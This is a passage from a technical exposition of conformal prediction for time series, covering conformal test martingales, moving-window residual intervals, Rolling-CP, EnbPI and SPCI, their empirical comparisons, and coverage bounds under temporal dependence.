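Independent, uniform p-values can also be used to test exchangeability as the stream runs. The test tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on each p-value before it arrives. To bet, the gambler chooses a function $f$, and the capital is multiplied by $f(p)$ when the p-value $p$ arrives. The bet is fair if the average of $f(p)$ over uniform p-values is 1. If the scores are exchangeable, the gambler can't expect to make money from fair bets, so a large capital is evidence against exchangeability. The capital process is called a conformal test martingale.

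An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives the evidence a precise meaning. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, and let $P$ be the probability that this ever happens. The average final capital is then at least $20P$. Fair bets cannot raise the average above 1, so $P$ is at most 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on.

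Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple bet that profits from rising scores, which have small p-values:

$$f(p) = \frac{1-\lambda p}{1-\lambda/2},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a p-value of 0 multiplies the capital by 4/3, and a p-value of 1 multiplies it by 2/3. The ten example scores give the following results, using p-values without smoothing, which can only lower the expected capital:

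| Score | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1/5 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 2/7 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1/5 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The capital ends at 0.90, so there is no evidence against exchangeability. If the scores had risen at every step, the capital would have reached 3.1 after ten scores and passed 20 at the eighteenth. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008 for ten steadily rising scores, so it would have rejected exchangeability sooner. But that test is valid only when run once, on a record of fixed length, whereas the gambler may check the capital after every score.

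Vovk ran a more elaborate martingale on the postal images in their original order. Its capital reached $4.7 \times 10^{18}$, whereas it ended at 0.014 on the same images in random order.

Another betting strategy is based on which p-values have been common so far. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, puts ten dummy p-values in each, and bets more on the fuller bins. If 30 of the first 100 p-values fell in the lowest bin and the next one did too, the capital would double, since $(10+30)/(10+10) = 2$. Vovk tried this on 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company. The capital ended at 100.5, which counts as decisive evidence on Harold Jeffreys's scale, but the evidence emerged only near the end, after about 650 absences. The p-values in this dataset tended to be large, so a bet on small ones would have lost money.

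The test has some important weaknesses:

- **It loses money while nothing is wrong.** A capital that has sunk to 0.014 must grow about 1,400-fold to reach 20, so a late change can go unnoticed for a long time. One remedy is to raise an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor $c$ from its lowest point since the last alarm. False alarms then do happen, but the expected wait for one is at least $c$ steps. With $c = 8{,}760$, that is a year of hourly data. Even so, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that the standard procedures can have long delays.
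- **The threshold is cautious.** The limit of 20 covers an unlimited run. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates lower thresholds for monitoring that ends at a known time, and these detect violations more often.
- **It can miss a real change.** Exchangeable scores give uniform p-values, but the converse is false. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change after which the p-values stay uniform, even though the score makes the best possible use of the original distribution. Since a miss is a p-value of at most $\alpha$, coverage remains on target in such a case. The model may still be out of date and its intervals wider than they need to be.

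The gambler must also bet on p-values from a growing calibration set. If the calibration set is fixed, misses tend to follow misses, so a gambler who knows this can make money even when the scores are exchangeable.

### Dropping the oldest score

Many time series forecasters replace the oldest score with each new one, so the calibration set always holds the latest $m$ scores. If the scores are exchangeable, every interval still has coverage $k/(m+1)$, because the rank proof works for any $m+1$ of them. However, the misses are no longer independent.

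The dependence between misses is clearest with the smallest window, $m = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the interval misses when the new score exceeds the previous one, which has probability 1/2. Two misses in a row require three scores in increasing order. This is one of six equally likely orders, so the probability is 1/6 instead of the 1/4 for independent misses. The chance of another miss after a miss is therefore 1/3. It is below 1/2 because the next score has to exceed the larger of the previous two.

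In this case dependence makes realized coverage steadier. Over 100 predictions the expected number of misses is 50 with or without dependence, but the standard deviation is 2.9, compared with 5 for independent misses. For any window length, misses more than $m$ steps apart depend on separate sets of scores, so with independent scores the law of large numbers still applies and realized coverage converges to $k/(m+1)$. Under exchangeability, a window discards data without improving validity, so the reason to use one is to handle drift.

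### Refitting the model after every observation

A forecaster may also want to update the model itself, but this breaks the rank proof. The proof relies on exchanging $S_i$ with $S_{n+1}$, and these scores now come from different models. Suppose a linear regression has 200 inputs, as in an experiment below, and the forecaster refits it after every observation. By the formula from Das and colleagues, the squared error on new data averages about three times the noise variance after 300 observations and 1.04 times after 5,000. Scores from early models are therefore too large for the current one, even if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

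In this example the intervals would be too wide. If the updates made the model worse, the intervals would be too narrow, and coverage could fall to zero. The running test has a similar problem, because its capital can grow when the model changes but the data do not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines that case, in which the monitored model produces its own scores.

Full conformal prediction solves the problem by scoring all the data again with a separate model for each candidate value. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) proposes Rolling-CP, a method that needs less computation. It fits each model once and never splits the data, using each observation first to test the current model and then to help train the next one.

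Let $\hat f_i$ be the model trained on the first $i-1$ observations, and $R_i$ the size of its error on observation $i$. For each $i$ from 1 to $n$, Rolling-CP compares $R_i$ with the size of the error $\hat f_i$ would make if the next observation were a candidate value $y$. It includes $y$ in the prediction set if the candidate's error is larger in fewer than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of these comparisons.

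With 99 observations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 90. A candidate loses comparison $i$ when it lies outside the interval centered on $\hat f_i$'s forecast with half-width $R_i$. The prediction set therefore contains every value that lies in at least ten of the 99 intervals. If the model never changed, all the intervals would have the same center, and the rule would be the split recipe. When the model does change, the rule requires a forecast of the next value from every earlier version of the model.

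Each comparison on its own is fair, because $\hat f_i$ has seen neither observation $i$ nor the next one. But different models can rank the same observations differently, so the number of losses need not be evenly distributed. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$ for any exchangeable data and any way of updating the model. For independent data without ties, the proof goes as follows for the case of 99 observations:

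1. Hold the 99 observations fixed, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the next one loses comparison $i$. These probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, because observation $i$ is a fresh draw for the model $\hat f_i$.
2. A miss means at least 90 losses, so the next observation wins at most 9 comparisons. Among the 19 comparisons with the smallest $p_i$, it must therefore lose at least 10.
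3. The smallest of 99 uniform numbers averages 1/100, the second smallest 2/100, and so on. The expected number of losses in those 19 comparisons is $(1 + 2 + \cdots + 19)/100 = 1.9$.
4. A count that averages 1.9 can reach 10 with probability at most 1.9/10. The chance of a miss is at most 19%, so coverage is at least 81%.

Removing the factor of two requires further assumptions. For independent data, Cheng and colleagues construct sequences of scores whose coverage converges to any chosen level above $1-2\alpha$, up to 100%.

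Coverage gets closer to $1-\alpha$ if later versions of the model rarely reverse the order in which an earlier one ranks two observations. If reversals occur with frequency $\nu$, the bound falls below $1-\alpha$ by $2\sqrt{\nu}$, plus a small term for the early period. This condition is demanding, since with $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound improves on the 80% guarantee only if fewer than one pair in 400 changes order. Another bound applies to the data in hand, but it is loose. With 10,000 independent observations and $\alpha = 0.1$, it guarantees only about 55% coverage with 95% confidence.

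Coverage in the experiments was much better than these bounds guarantee. In linear regression with 200 inputs and 40,000 observations, average coverage over 100 simulated streams was very close to the target. Cheng and colleagues also compared the method with split conformal prediction on 400 streams of up to 5,000 observations. They trained the split version on either the first 1,000 observations or half of the data so far. Coverage was similar, and the Rolling-CP sets became substantially narrower as the stream grew.

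Coverage was also near the target for a five-class classifier that learned from 10,000 observations one at a time, even though the model fluctuated a lot. In the largest experiment, a neural network was trained in one pass over 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and its prediction sets had reasonable coverage on 1,000 others. This experiment used a single training run, so it cannot test a guarantee that averages over training data.

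All of these data were exchangeable by construction. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether Rolling-CP keeps its coverage on time series or loses much of it.

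## Intervals from a moving window of recent residuals

Rolling-CP needs a forecast from every earlier version of the model. A simpler and widely used approach keeps one current model and applies the split recipe to the latest $m$ scores. The window moves forward by one score with each observation:

1. Forecast the next value.
2. Sort the last $m$ scores and take the conformal quantile $\hat q$, which is the $k$-th smallest with $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$.
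3. Issue the interval from the forecast minus $\hat q$ to the forecast plus $\hat q$.
4. Observe the value and compute its score.
5. Append the new score to the window, drop the oldest one, and return to step 1.

In the worked example, the ten scores were 2, 5, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 7, 9 in time order. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the conformal quantile was 9, and a forecast of 100 gave the interval 91 to 109. Suppose the actual value is 115, which falls outside the interval. Its score, 15, replaces the oldest score, 2. The sorted window is now 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, and its ninth smallest score is 12. If the next forecast is 104, the interval runs from 92 to 116.

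A score of 1,500 would have had the same effect as 15. The quantile rises further only after a second large score, so if the next score were 14, the quantile would rise to 14. The quantile adjusts more slowly with a longer window. With 100 scores and a 90% target, it reaches a new, higher level of error only after ten scores at that level. The section on drift covers the choice of $m$.

### Warm-up and refitting

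Before issuing the first interval, a forecaster needs enough scores to start the window, at least 9 for a 90% target. They can come from a calibration set, as in the split recipe, or from rolling-origin evaluation, a standard way to test forecasting models. In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster goes through the record in order, refits the model at each time on everything up to then, and records the error of its next forecast. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, points out that a forecaster who runs such tests already has the scores.

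Refitting improves the forecasts but leaves the window with scores from several models, which can make the intervals too wide or too narrow for the newest one. If refits are rare, this problem lasts only until the window has filled with scores from the new model. A forecaster can avoid it by training each new model only on data older than the window and scoring it on the $m$ observations inside. This repeats the split recipe from scratch, but the model is then not trained on the latest $m$ observations.

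### Forecasts several steps ahead

A grid operator may need at noon a forecast for 16:00. The score of a forecast made at time $t$ for $h$ steps ahead is

$$S_{t,h} = |Y_{t+h} - \hat Y_{t+h|t}|,$$

where $\hat Y_{t+h|t}$ is the point forecast. Errors usually grow with the horizon $h$, so each horizon needs its own window.

A score is available only once its target value has arrived. At noon, the latest usable four-hour score belongs to the forecast issued at 8:00. The errors of the forecasts issued at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 are still unknown. In general, the window at time $t$ is

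$$S_{t-h,h},\ S_{t-h-1,h},\ \ldots,\ S_{t-h-m+1,h}.$$

For a forecast made at time $T$ with horizon $h$, the window of scores should end at time $T-h$, because later scores depend on values not yet observed. The calibration step of Halkiewicz's main algorithm lists the scores from times $T-1$ to $T-m$, so when $h$ exceeds 1 it includes $h-1$ scores that can't be computed yet. The step before it correctly computes scores only up to time $T-h$.

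Overlap between successive forecasts causes a second problem. In the autoregression $Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, a forecaster who knows $\varphi$ makes independent one-step errors. The two-step error of the same forecaster is

$$Y_{t+2} - \varphi^2 Y_t = \varepsilon_{t+2} + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The next two-step error also contains $\varepsilon_{t+2}$, so successive errors are correlated. For $\varphi = 0.8$, their correlation is 0.49. For four-step forecasts, the correlation is 0.71 between successive errors, 0.45 between errors two steps apart, 0.22 between errors three steps apart and zero beyond that. Even a perfect model therefore produces dependent scores when it forecasts several steps ahead.

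In this example, keeping only every $h$-th score solves the problem, because forecast errors $h$ steps apart share no noise terms. A 90% interval for four hours ahead then needs at least 36 hours of scores instead of 12. In real data, the dependence between scores rarely disappears completely after $h$ steps.

The overlap can also be useful, since part of the next error is already visible in recent ones. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, compare the plain moving window with a method called AcMCP, which predicts the next $h$-step error from earlier errors and also adjusts the interval after hits and misses. They use official price forecasts for the Australian electricity market in April 2026, a target of 90%, and a window of 192 scores, or two days of quarter-hours. Both methods set the lower and upper limits separately. For New South Wales, with widths in Australian dollars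 per megawatt-hour:

| Horizon | Plain window: coverage | Plain window: mean width | AcMCP: coverage | AcMCP: mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90.5% | 38.4 | 89.1% | 34.7 |
| 30 minutes | 90.5% | 48.2 | 88.9% | 43.7 |
| 45 minutes | 90.6% | 57.5 | 88.7% | 50.5 |
| 60 minutes | 90.7% | 67.8 | 89.0% | 60.1 |

AcMCP's intervals are about a tenth narrower than the plain window's but miss slightly more often. The plain window is marginally better overall on the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to the distance of any miss. The plain window did less well in South Australia, where it covered 87.5% of prices.

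These coverage figures are for one horizon at a time. A simple way to keep the whole path of $H$ future values inside the intervals with probability $1-\alpha$ is to use the error level $\alpha/H$ at each horizon. For 12 horizons and $\alpha = 0.1$, each horizon then needs at least 119 scores, or about ten years of monthly data.

### EnbPI: residuals without a split

The split recipe withholds the calibration data from the model. EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals, uses every observation for both purposes. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, introduced it. Given $T$ past observations with their inputs, EnbPI works as follows:

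1. Draw $B$ bootstrap samples, each consisting of $T$ observations picked at random with replacement. Fit the forecasting model to each sample.
2. For each past observation $i$, average the forecasts of the models whose samples do not contain $i$. The observed value minus this average is the leave-one-out residual.
3. Forecast the next value by averaging the leave-one-out forecasters.
4. For each $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$, find the distance between the $\beta$-quantile and the $(1-\alpha+\beta)$-quantile of the $T$ residuals. Choose the $\beta$ with the smallest distance, and add the two quantiles to the forecast to get the interval.
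5. After every $s$ new observations, append their residuals to the window and drop the $s$ oldest. Do not refit the models.

A bootstrap sample omits any given observation with probability $(1-1/T)^T$, or about 37%, so with 25 models, about nine are available to score each observation. Xu and Xie recommend 20 to 50 models, each fitted only once. The jackknife+, an earlier leave-one-out method, would need $B \times T$ fits for an ensemble of $B$ models.

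The random sampling has the same drawback as a random split. A sample that leaves out an observation can still contain its neighbors, which can make the leave-one-out residuals too small.

The search in step 4 suits skewed errors. The ten signed residuals from the split recipe, sorted, are −4, −3, −1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the limits are the smallest and eighth smallest residuals, −4 and 8. With $\beta = 0.1$ they are −4 and 9, and with $\beta = 0.2$ they are −3 and 12. The limits are closest together at $\beta = 0$, so a forecast of 100 gives the interval 96 to 108.

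That interval is too narrow for such a small window. Under exchangeability, the next residual falls between the smallest and the eighth smallest of ten with probability 7/11, or 64%. EnbPI uses plain quantiles without the correction for the next score, and choosing the narrowest interval tends to lower coverage further. The shortfall shrinks as the window grows, and with 1,000 residuals the same calculation gives 79.8%.

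### Why EnbPI's coverage approaches the target

Xu and Xie assume that each value is a fixed function of its inputs plus an error,

$$Y_t = f(X_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the user knew $f$ and the distribution of the errors, adding two quantiles of that distribution to $f$ would give an interval with exactly the right coverage. EnbPI instead uses the distribution of the residuals in the window. This differs from the true distribution because the window contains only $T$ residuals, and because the model's estimate of $f$ is imperfect, so the residuals differ from the true errors.

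Let $\delta_T$ limit the second difference, both as a root mean square over the window and at the new point. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution whose cumulative probability never rises faster than a rate $L$, then

$$\left|P(Y_{T+1} \in C \mid X_{T+1}) - (1-\alpha)\right| \le 12\sqrt{\frac{\log(16T)}{T}} + 4(L+1)\left(\delta_T^{2/3} + \delta_T\right).$$

The probability is conditional on the inputs $X_{T+1}$, so this result is stronger than marginal coverage. The gap closes as $T$ grows if $\delta_T$ shrinks to zero, which requires the model to converge to the true $f$. The rank proof doesn't require this convergence. Some models converge under suitable conditions, such as sparse linear regression when the true relationship is sparse and linear.

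Xu and Xie extend the result to dependent errors that are stationary and strongly mixing, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent. If the coefficients that measure this dependence sum to less than $M$, the first term becomes $12(M/2)^{1/3}(\log T)^{2/3}/T^{1/3}$.

These bounds are too loose to guarantee useful coverage for records of ordinary length. With independent errors and a perfect model, the first bound allows a coverage gap of 42 percentage points at 10,000 observations. It falls below 5 points only at about a million observations, which is 114 years of hourly data. With mixing errors and $M = 1$, the bound at a million observations is still 55 points. Xu and Xie describe the rate as a worst case and rely on experiments to show how well the method works on smaller samples. The same theory covers split conformal prediction, with $T$ as the number of calibration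 scores.

### EnbPI on solar data

The main experiment used hourly solar radiation in Atlanta in 2018, excluding night hours, with a target coverage of 90%. Xu and Xie trained on the first part of the year and tested on the rest. The competing methods included split conformal prediction and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error level after each observation according to whether the interval contained it.

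| Method | Coverage, 10% of data for training | Mean width | Coverage, 28% for training | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnbPI | 89.3% | 205 | 90.5% | 227 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 82.8% | 179 | 90.9% | 212 |
| Split conformal | 64.6% | 105 | 76.0% | 166 |

EnbPI was close to the target in both cases, but the comparison with split conformal prediction shows little about the value of the ensemble. The split method kept its calibration scores from the first 10% of the year, which ends in early February, while EnbPI's window moved into the summer, when errors were larger. A split method with a moving window would have been a fairer comparison. The EnbPI figures also come from whichever of four forecasting models gave the narrowest intervals with valid coverage.

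Xu and Xie also lowered the error levels of the other methods until their intervals were about as wide as EnbPI's. With 10% of the data for training, split conformal prediction covered 84.8%, still less than EnbPI. But with 28%, a method based on quantile forests covered 93.1% with slightly narrower intervals than EnbPI's.

In a harder test, Xu and Xie removed a quarter of the data at random and issued intervals for five hours at a time. Coverage at each hour of the day was near 90% over the whole test period, but over 30-day periods it was much worse in summer, especially in August. In a simulation where $f$ changed suddenly, EnbPI's intervals widened but still missed many values until Xu and Xie refitted the models on 60 observations from after the change.

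### SPCI: predicting the next residual's quantiles

EnbPI treats all residuals in the window alike, whatever has just happened. When residuals are correlated, the latest ones carry information about the next. Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) uses that information. Xu and Xie (2022), in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, give these steps:

1. Turn the window of past residuals into training examples. The inputs of each example are $w$ successive residuals, and the outcome is the residual that came next.
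2. Fit a quantile regression to these examples.
3. Give it the latest $w$ residuals, and let it predict the $\beta$-quantile and the $(1-\alpha+\beta)$-quantile of the next one. As in EnbPI, choose the $\beta$ that makes the interval narrowest.
4. Add the two quantiles to the point forecast and issue the interval.
5. Observe the value, update the window and refit the quantile regression.

The quantile regression is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort past patterns into groups. Each tree gives equal weight to the residuals that followed patterns in the same group as the current one, and no weight to the rest. The forest averages these weights over all trees and takes a weighted quantile of the residuals. SPCI's intervals therefore depend most on residuals that followed similar patterns, whereas a moving window weights all recent residuals equally.

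If the residuals follow the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ and standard normal noise, their standard deviation is 1.67, and a long moving window gives 90% limits of about ±2.74. Right after a residual of 3, the next one is normal with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1, so it falls within those limits only 63% of the time. After a residual of 0, the next one does 99% of the time. The ideal limits given the last residual are 0.8 times that residual, plus or minus 1.645. They have 90% coverage whatever the last residual is, and they are 40% narrower than the moving-window limits.

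A forecaster who noticed the correlation could get the same gain by adding 0.8 times the last residual to the point forecast and using a plain window. With SPCI, the forecaster doesn't have to work out the form of the dependence first. SPCI can also respond to dependence in the size of the errors, such as alternating calm and volatile spells, which correcting the point forecast would not remove. If the residuals are independent, fitting a forest only adds noise.

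### What guarantee remains for SPCI

Xu and Xie prove that SPCI's coverage given the recent past converges to $1-\alpha$ as the window grows. The proof assumes that the next residual depends smoothly on the recent ones, that this relationship does not change over time, and that the dependence between residuals fades as they get further apart in time. Unlike the theory for EnbPI, it does not require the forecaster to converge to the true $f$. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error for any finite window.

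One condition of the theorem is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proof. It limits the weight of each past residual to a constant divided by the number of residuals. But the proof requires the forest to put nearly all its weight on patterns increasingly close to the current one, and for continuous residuals these make up a shrinking share of the record. If dependence fades quickly, requiring only that the largest weight tends to zero would be enough and would avoid the conflict.

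SPCI has a finite-sample guarantee only in a modified form, with a separate calibration set, ordinary quantiles instead of the forest, and no updates. This modified form is the split recipe, and its guarantee still requires the $n+1$ correction, which is missing from the paper's formula.

### SPCI on wind, electricity and solar data

Xu and Xie tested SPCI on three series with a target coverage of 90%, training on the first 80% of each and testing on the rest. The series are wind speeds from one week at wind farms in the central United States, electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, and solar data, again from Atlanta. Interval widths are in each series's own units.

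| Series | SPCI: coverage | SPCI: width | EnbPI: coverage | EnbPI: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 95% | 2.65 | 93% | 6.38 |
| Electricity transfers | 93% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.32 |
| Solar radiation | 91% | 47.61 | 88% | 48.95 |

Both methods used the same kind of forecasting model, so the differences in width come mostly from how they compute quantiles. The gain is large for wind and small for solar, but the wind result is based on only about 134 test readings from a week of 15-minute data. To predict several steps ahead, SPCI fits a separate forecaster and forest for each horizon. Its intervals widened with the horizon in the wind data, whereas EnbPI gives every interval in a batch the same width.

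SPCI did less well in simulations where the residuals were nearly independent but their distribution changed, with coverage of 89% under gradual drift and 87% with two sudden changes. Xu and Xie reached 90% by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.09 and 0.075, respectively, but a forecaster would not know the right adjustment in advance.

### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons have been less favorable to EnbPI and SPCI. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, used automatically chosen ARIMA models to forecast more than 3,000 monthly sales series up to 12 months ahead. EnbPI and SPCI both fell short of the 90% coverage target, SPCI by the most. The plain moving window with separate scores for each horizon had the best Winkler score. Monthly series are hard for SPCI because they add only 12 residuals a year for fitting its forest. Sabashvili also left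 all methods at their default settings.

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, used forecasts from three large pretrained models on four series, with a target of 80%. For electricity demand in New York State, forecast with the model Chronos, coverage fell as the horizon grew:

| Steps ahead | EnbPI | SPCI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| 5–8 | 77.2% | 74.8% |
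| 9–16 | 75.4% | 71.4% |

In Cho and Matteson's tests on bike-rental, river-flow and electricity series, EnbPI's coverage was closer to the target than SPCI's at every horizon beyond four steps, with all three forecasting models. They nevertheless describe SPCI as strictly better than EnbPI.

They also measured how far coverage over 100 successive forecasts typically strayed from 80%. It would stray by about 4 percentage points if each interval independently had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For New York demand one to four steps ahead, it strayed by 15.9 points for EnbPI, 13.3 for SPCI and 8.0 for Chronos's own intervals. It strayed by 5.7 points for Cho and Matteson's own method, which predicts the size of the next error with a volatility model from econometrics. Unlike the conformal methods, this method assumes a form for the error distribution.

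The studies disagree partly because they use different forecasters. Xu and Xie used random forests with both methods, which left strongly correlated residuals in the solar data. A well-fitted ARIMA model leaves less correlation for SPCI to use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also describes SPCI-T, a version that replaces SPCI's random forest with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to capture longer dependence.

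### Software

The R package conformalForecast, which Wang and Girolimetto describe, separates forecasting from calibration. Its function `cvforecast()` moves through a series, calls any user-supplied forecasting function and stores the errors by forecast time and horizon. `conformal()` then turns those errors into intervals. Setting its method to `"scp"` and `rolling = TRUE` gives the moving window, and `ncal` sets its length. The package tracks when each error becomes known, so it avoids the indexing mistake for longer horizons. Version 0.2.0 also includes weighted quantiles, AcMCP and two methods that react to hits and misses, but not EnbPI or SPCI.

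When new data arrive, `update()` extends the existing intervals instead of recomputing them. In the electricity-price example, updating four methods with an hour of new data took 0.11 seconds in total, compared with 39 seconds for a full rebuild, and gave the same intervals. The default quantile type matches the conformal definition. The other eight interpolate or round differently and do not automatically have the finite-sample guarantee.

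In Python, MAPIE includes EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference, and Xu and Xie have published code for both of their methods. StatsForecast and MLForecast build intervals for several horizons from rolling-origin errors, but StatsForecast's intervals fell short of 90% coverage in Sabashvili's test. The library sktime can add conformal intervals to any forecaster.

EnbPI is harder to add to an existing system than a moving window, because the user must be able to refit the forecasting model on resampled data. For this reason, *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) left EnbPI and SPCI out of its benchmark, where all methods had to share one forecaster. SPCI's forest can in principle run on past errors alone. A grid operator who buys forecasts from a supplier could therefore use SPCI's forest or a moving window, but not EnbPI's leave-one-out step.

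## How much coverage dependence between time points costs

In a stationary series the distribution of the scores does not drift, so only dependence between time points can break exchangeability. Barber and Pananjady measured what that dependence costs in a simulation that extends the moving-average example. Each error is the sum of the latest $t+1$ of a sequence of independent standard normal variables:

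$$e_i = W_{i-t} + W_{i-t+1} + \cdots + W_i.$$

Errors $h$ steps apart share $t+1-h$ terms. For $t = 10$, neighboring errors have a correlation of 10/11, or 0.91, and errors eleven steps apart have a correlation of zero. The forecaster knows the true relationship, so the residuals are exactly these errors. The interval uses the conformal quantile of $n$ absolute residuals and targets 90% coverage. Barber and Pananjady ran a million trials for each point in their plots, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points for the estimated coverage.

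Coverage was on target for $t = 0$, where the errors are independent, and below it for every larger $t$. The loss of coverage grew with the length of the dependence and shrank as the calibration set grew, roughly in proportion to $t/n$. Barber and Pananjady prove that the loss cannot exceed $t/(n+1)$. With $t = 10$ and 1,000 calibration scores, the loss is at most 10/1,001, or about one percentage point, even though neighboring errors are nearly identical.

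### Total variation distance and mixing

The proof relies on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to one event:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. Applying the same calculation to data from both distributions, such as reducing the data to scores, cannot increase this distance.

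Mixing coefficients use this distance to measure how quickly a series forgets its past. Delete $\tau$ successive values from a series, which leaves an earlier stretch and a later one. Then compare this list with one whose later stretch comes from an independent copy $Z'$ of the series:

$$\beta(\tau) = \max_j\, d_{TV}\big((Z_1, \ldots, Z_j, Z_{j+\tau+1}, \ldots, Z_{n+1}),\ (Z_1, \ldots, Z_j, Z'_{j+\tau+1}, \ldots, Z'_{n+1})\big).$$

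A small $\beta(\tau)$ means that values on either side of a gap of length $\tau$ are nearly independent, wherever the gap lies. A series is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(\tau)$ falls to zero as the gap grows. For the moving-average errors, $\beta(\tau)$ is zero once $\tau$ is at least $t$. For the autoregression with coefficient $\varphi$ and normal noise, $\beta(\tau)$ is multiplied by roughly $\varphi$ with each additional step.

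Measuring dependence by mixing can overstate how much it harms coverage. The badly calibrated thermometer's errors never become independent, however far apart in time they are, yet the intervals built from them have exact coverage.

### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady therefore introduce a measure that is zero for all exchangeable data. It compares two shortened versions of the list of $n+1$ scores. With ten scores, a gap of $\tau = 2$ and position $i = 3$, they are

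$$(S_1, S_2, S_3, S_4, S_5, S_8, S_9, S_{10}) \quad\text{and}\quad (S_6, S_7, S_8, S_9, S_{10}, S_1, S_2, S_3).$$

Each list consists of a stretch of five scores and a stretch of three, with two scores missing between them. The newest score comes last in the original order, and $S_3$ comes last after the switch. The switch coefficient $\Psi_{i,\tau}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, and $\bar\Psi_\tau$ is its average over all $n+1$ positions $i$. When $i$ is too close to the end for a gap to fit, the two lists are unbroken stretches that end in $S_{n+1}$ and $S_i$, which have the same distribution if the series is stationary.

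By stationarity, the two stretches of five also have the same distribution, as do the two stretches of three. The lists can differ in distribution only because of the dependence across the gap, so $\Psi_{i,\tau}$ is at most $2\beta(\tau)$.

If the score function comes from separate data and uses no past values, the theorem is

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha - \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

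The user doesn't have to choose $\tau$, which appears only in the analysis. The intervals come from the ordinary recipe.

The proof extends the rank proof. For $t = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the conformal rank is 901, and a gap of $\tau = 10$ makes every switch coefficient zero.

1. As before, the interval covers the next value exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is at most the 901st smallest of all 1,001 scores.
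2. Pick a position $i$ and delete ten scores to get the shortened list that ends in $S_{n+1}$. At least 891 of the 901 smallest scores remain, so the 891st smallest in the shortened list is no larger than the original threshold. Coverage is therefore at least the probability that the last entry, $S_{n+1}$, is at most the 891st smallest in its list.
3. Replace the list with the switched one, which ends in $S_i$. The same event now concerns $S_i$, and its probability changes by at most $\Psi_{i,10}$, which is zero.
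4. Put back the ten scores missing from the switched list. This cannot raise the 891st smallest entry, so coverage is at least the probability that $S_i$ is at most the 891st smallest of all 1,001 scores.
5. Average over the 1,001 positions. In any list, at least 891 scores are at or below the 891st smallest, so coverage is at least 891/1,001, or 89.0%.

The argument works because deleting a few scores changes a quantile very little. If the scores are exchangeable, no deletion is needed and the proof reduces to the original one.

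When dependence fades gradually, a longer gap requires deleting more scores but leaves less dependence across it. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) evaluates the minimum for autoregressive inputs and 2,000 time points. Its figures correspond to $\beta(\tau) = \varphi^\tau$, which gives the gaps below.

| Coefficient $\varphi$ | Best gap $\tau$ | Largest possible loss |
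|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57 | 3.3 points |
| 0.95 | 104 | 6.2 points |
| 0.99 | 368 | 23 points |

Coverage in that paper's simulations did not fall appreciably as $\varphi$ rose. But its method also adjusts the error level after hits and misses, so this is only weak evidence about the plain recipe.

### How sharp the bound is

The bound can be much larger than the actual loss of coverage, as a very small example shows. With the moving-average errors at $t = 1$, the signed error as the score, $n = 2$ and $\alpha = 1/3$, the interval misses when the third error is the largest. The formula for three normal variables gives this a probability of 37.5%, compared with 33.3% for exchangeable scores. Coverage therefore falls by 4.2 percentage points, while the bound with $\tau = 1$ allows a loss of 33 points.

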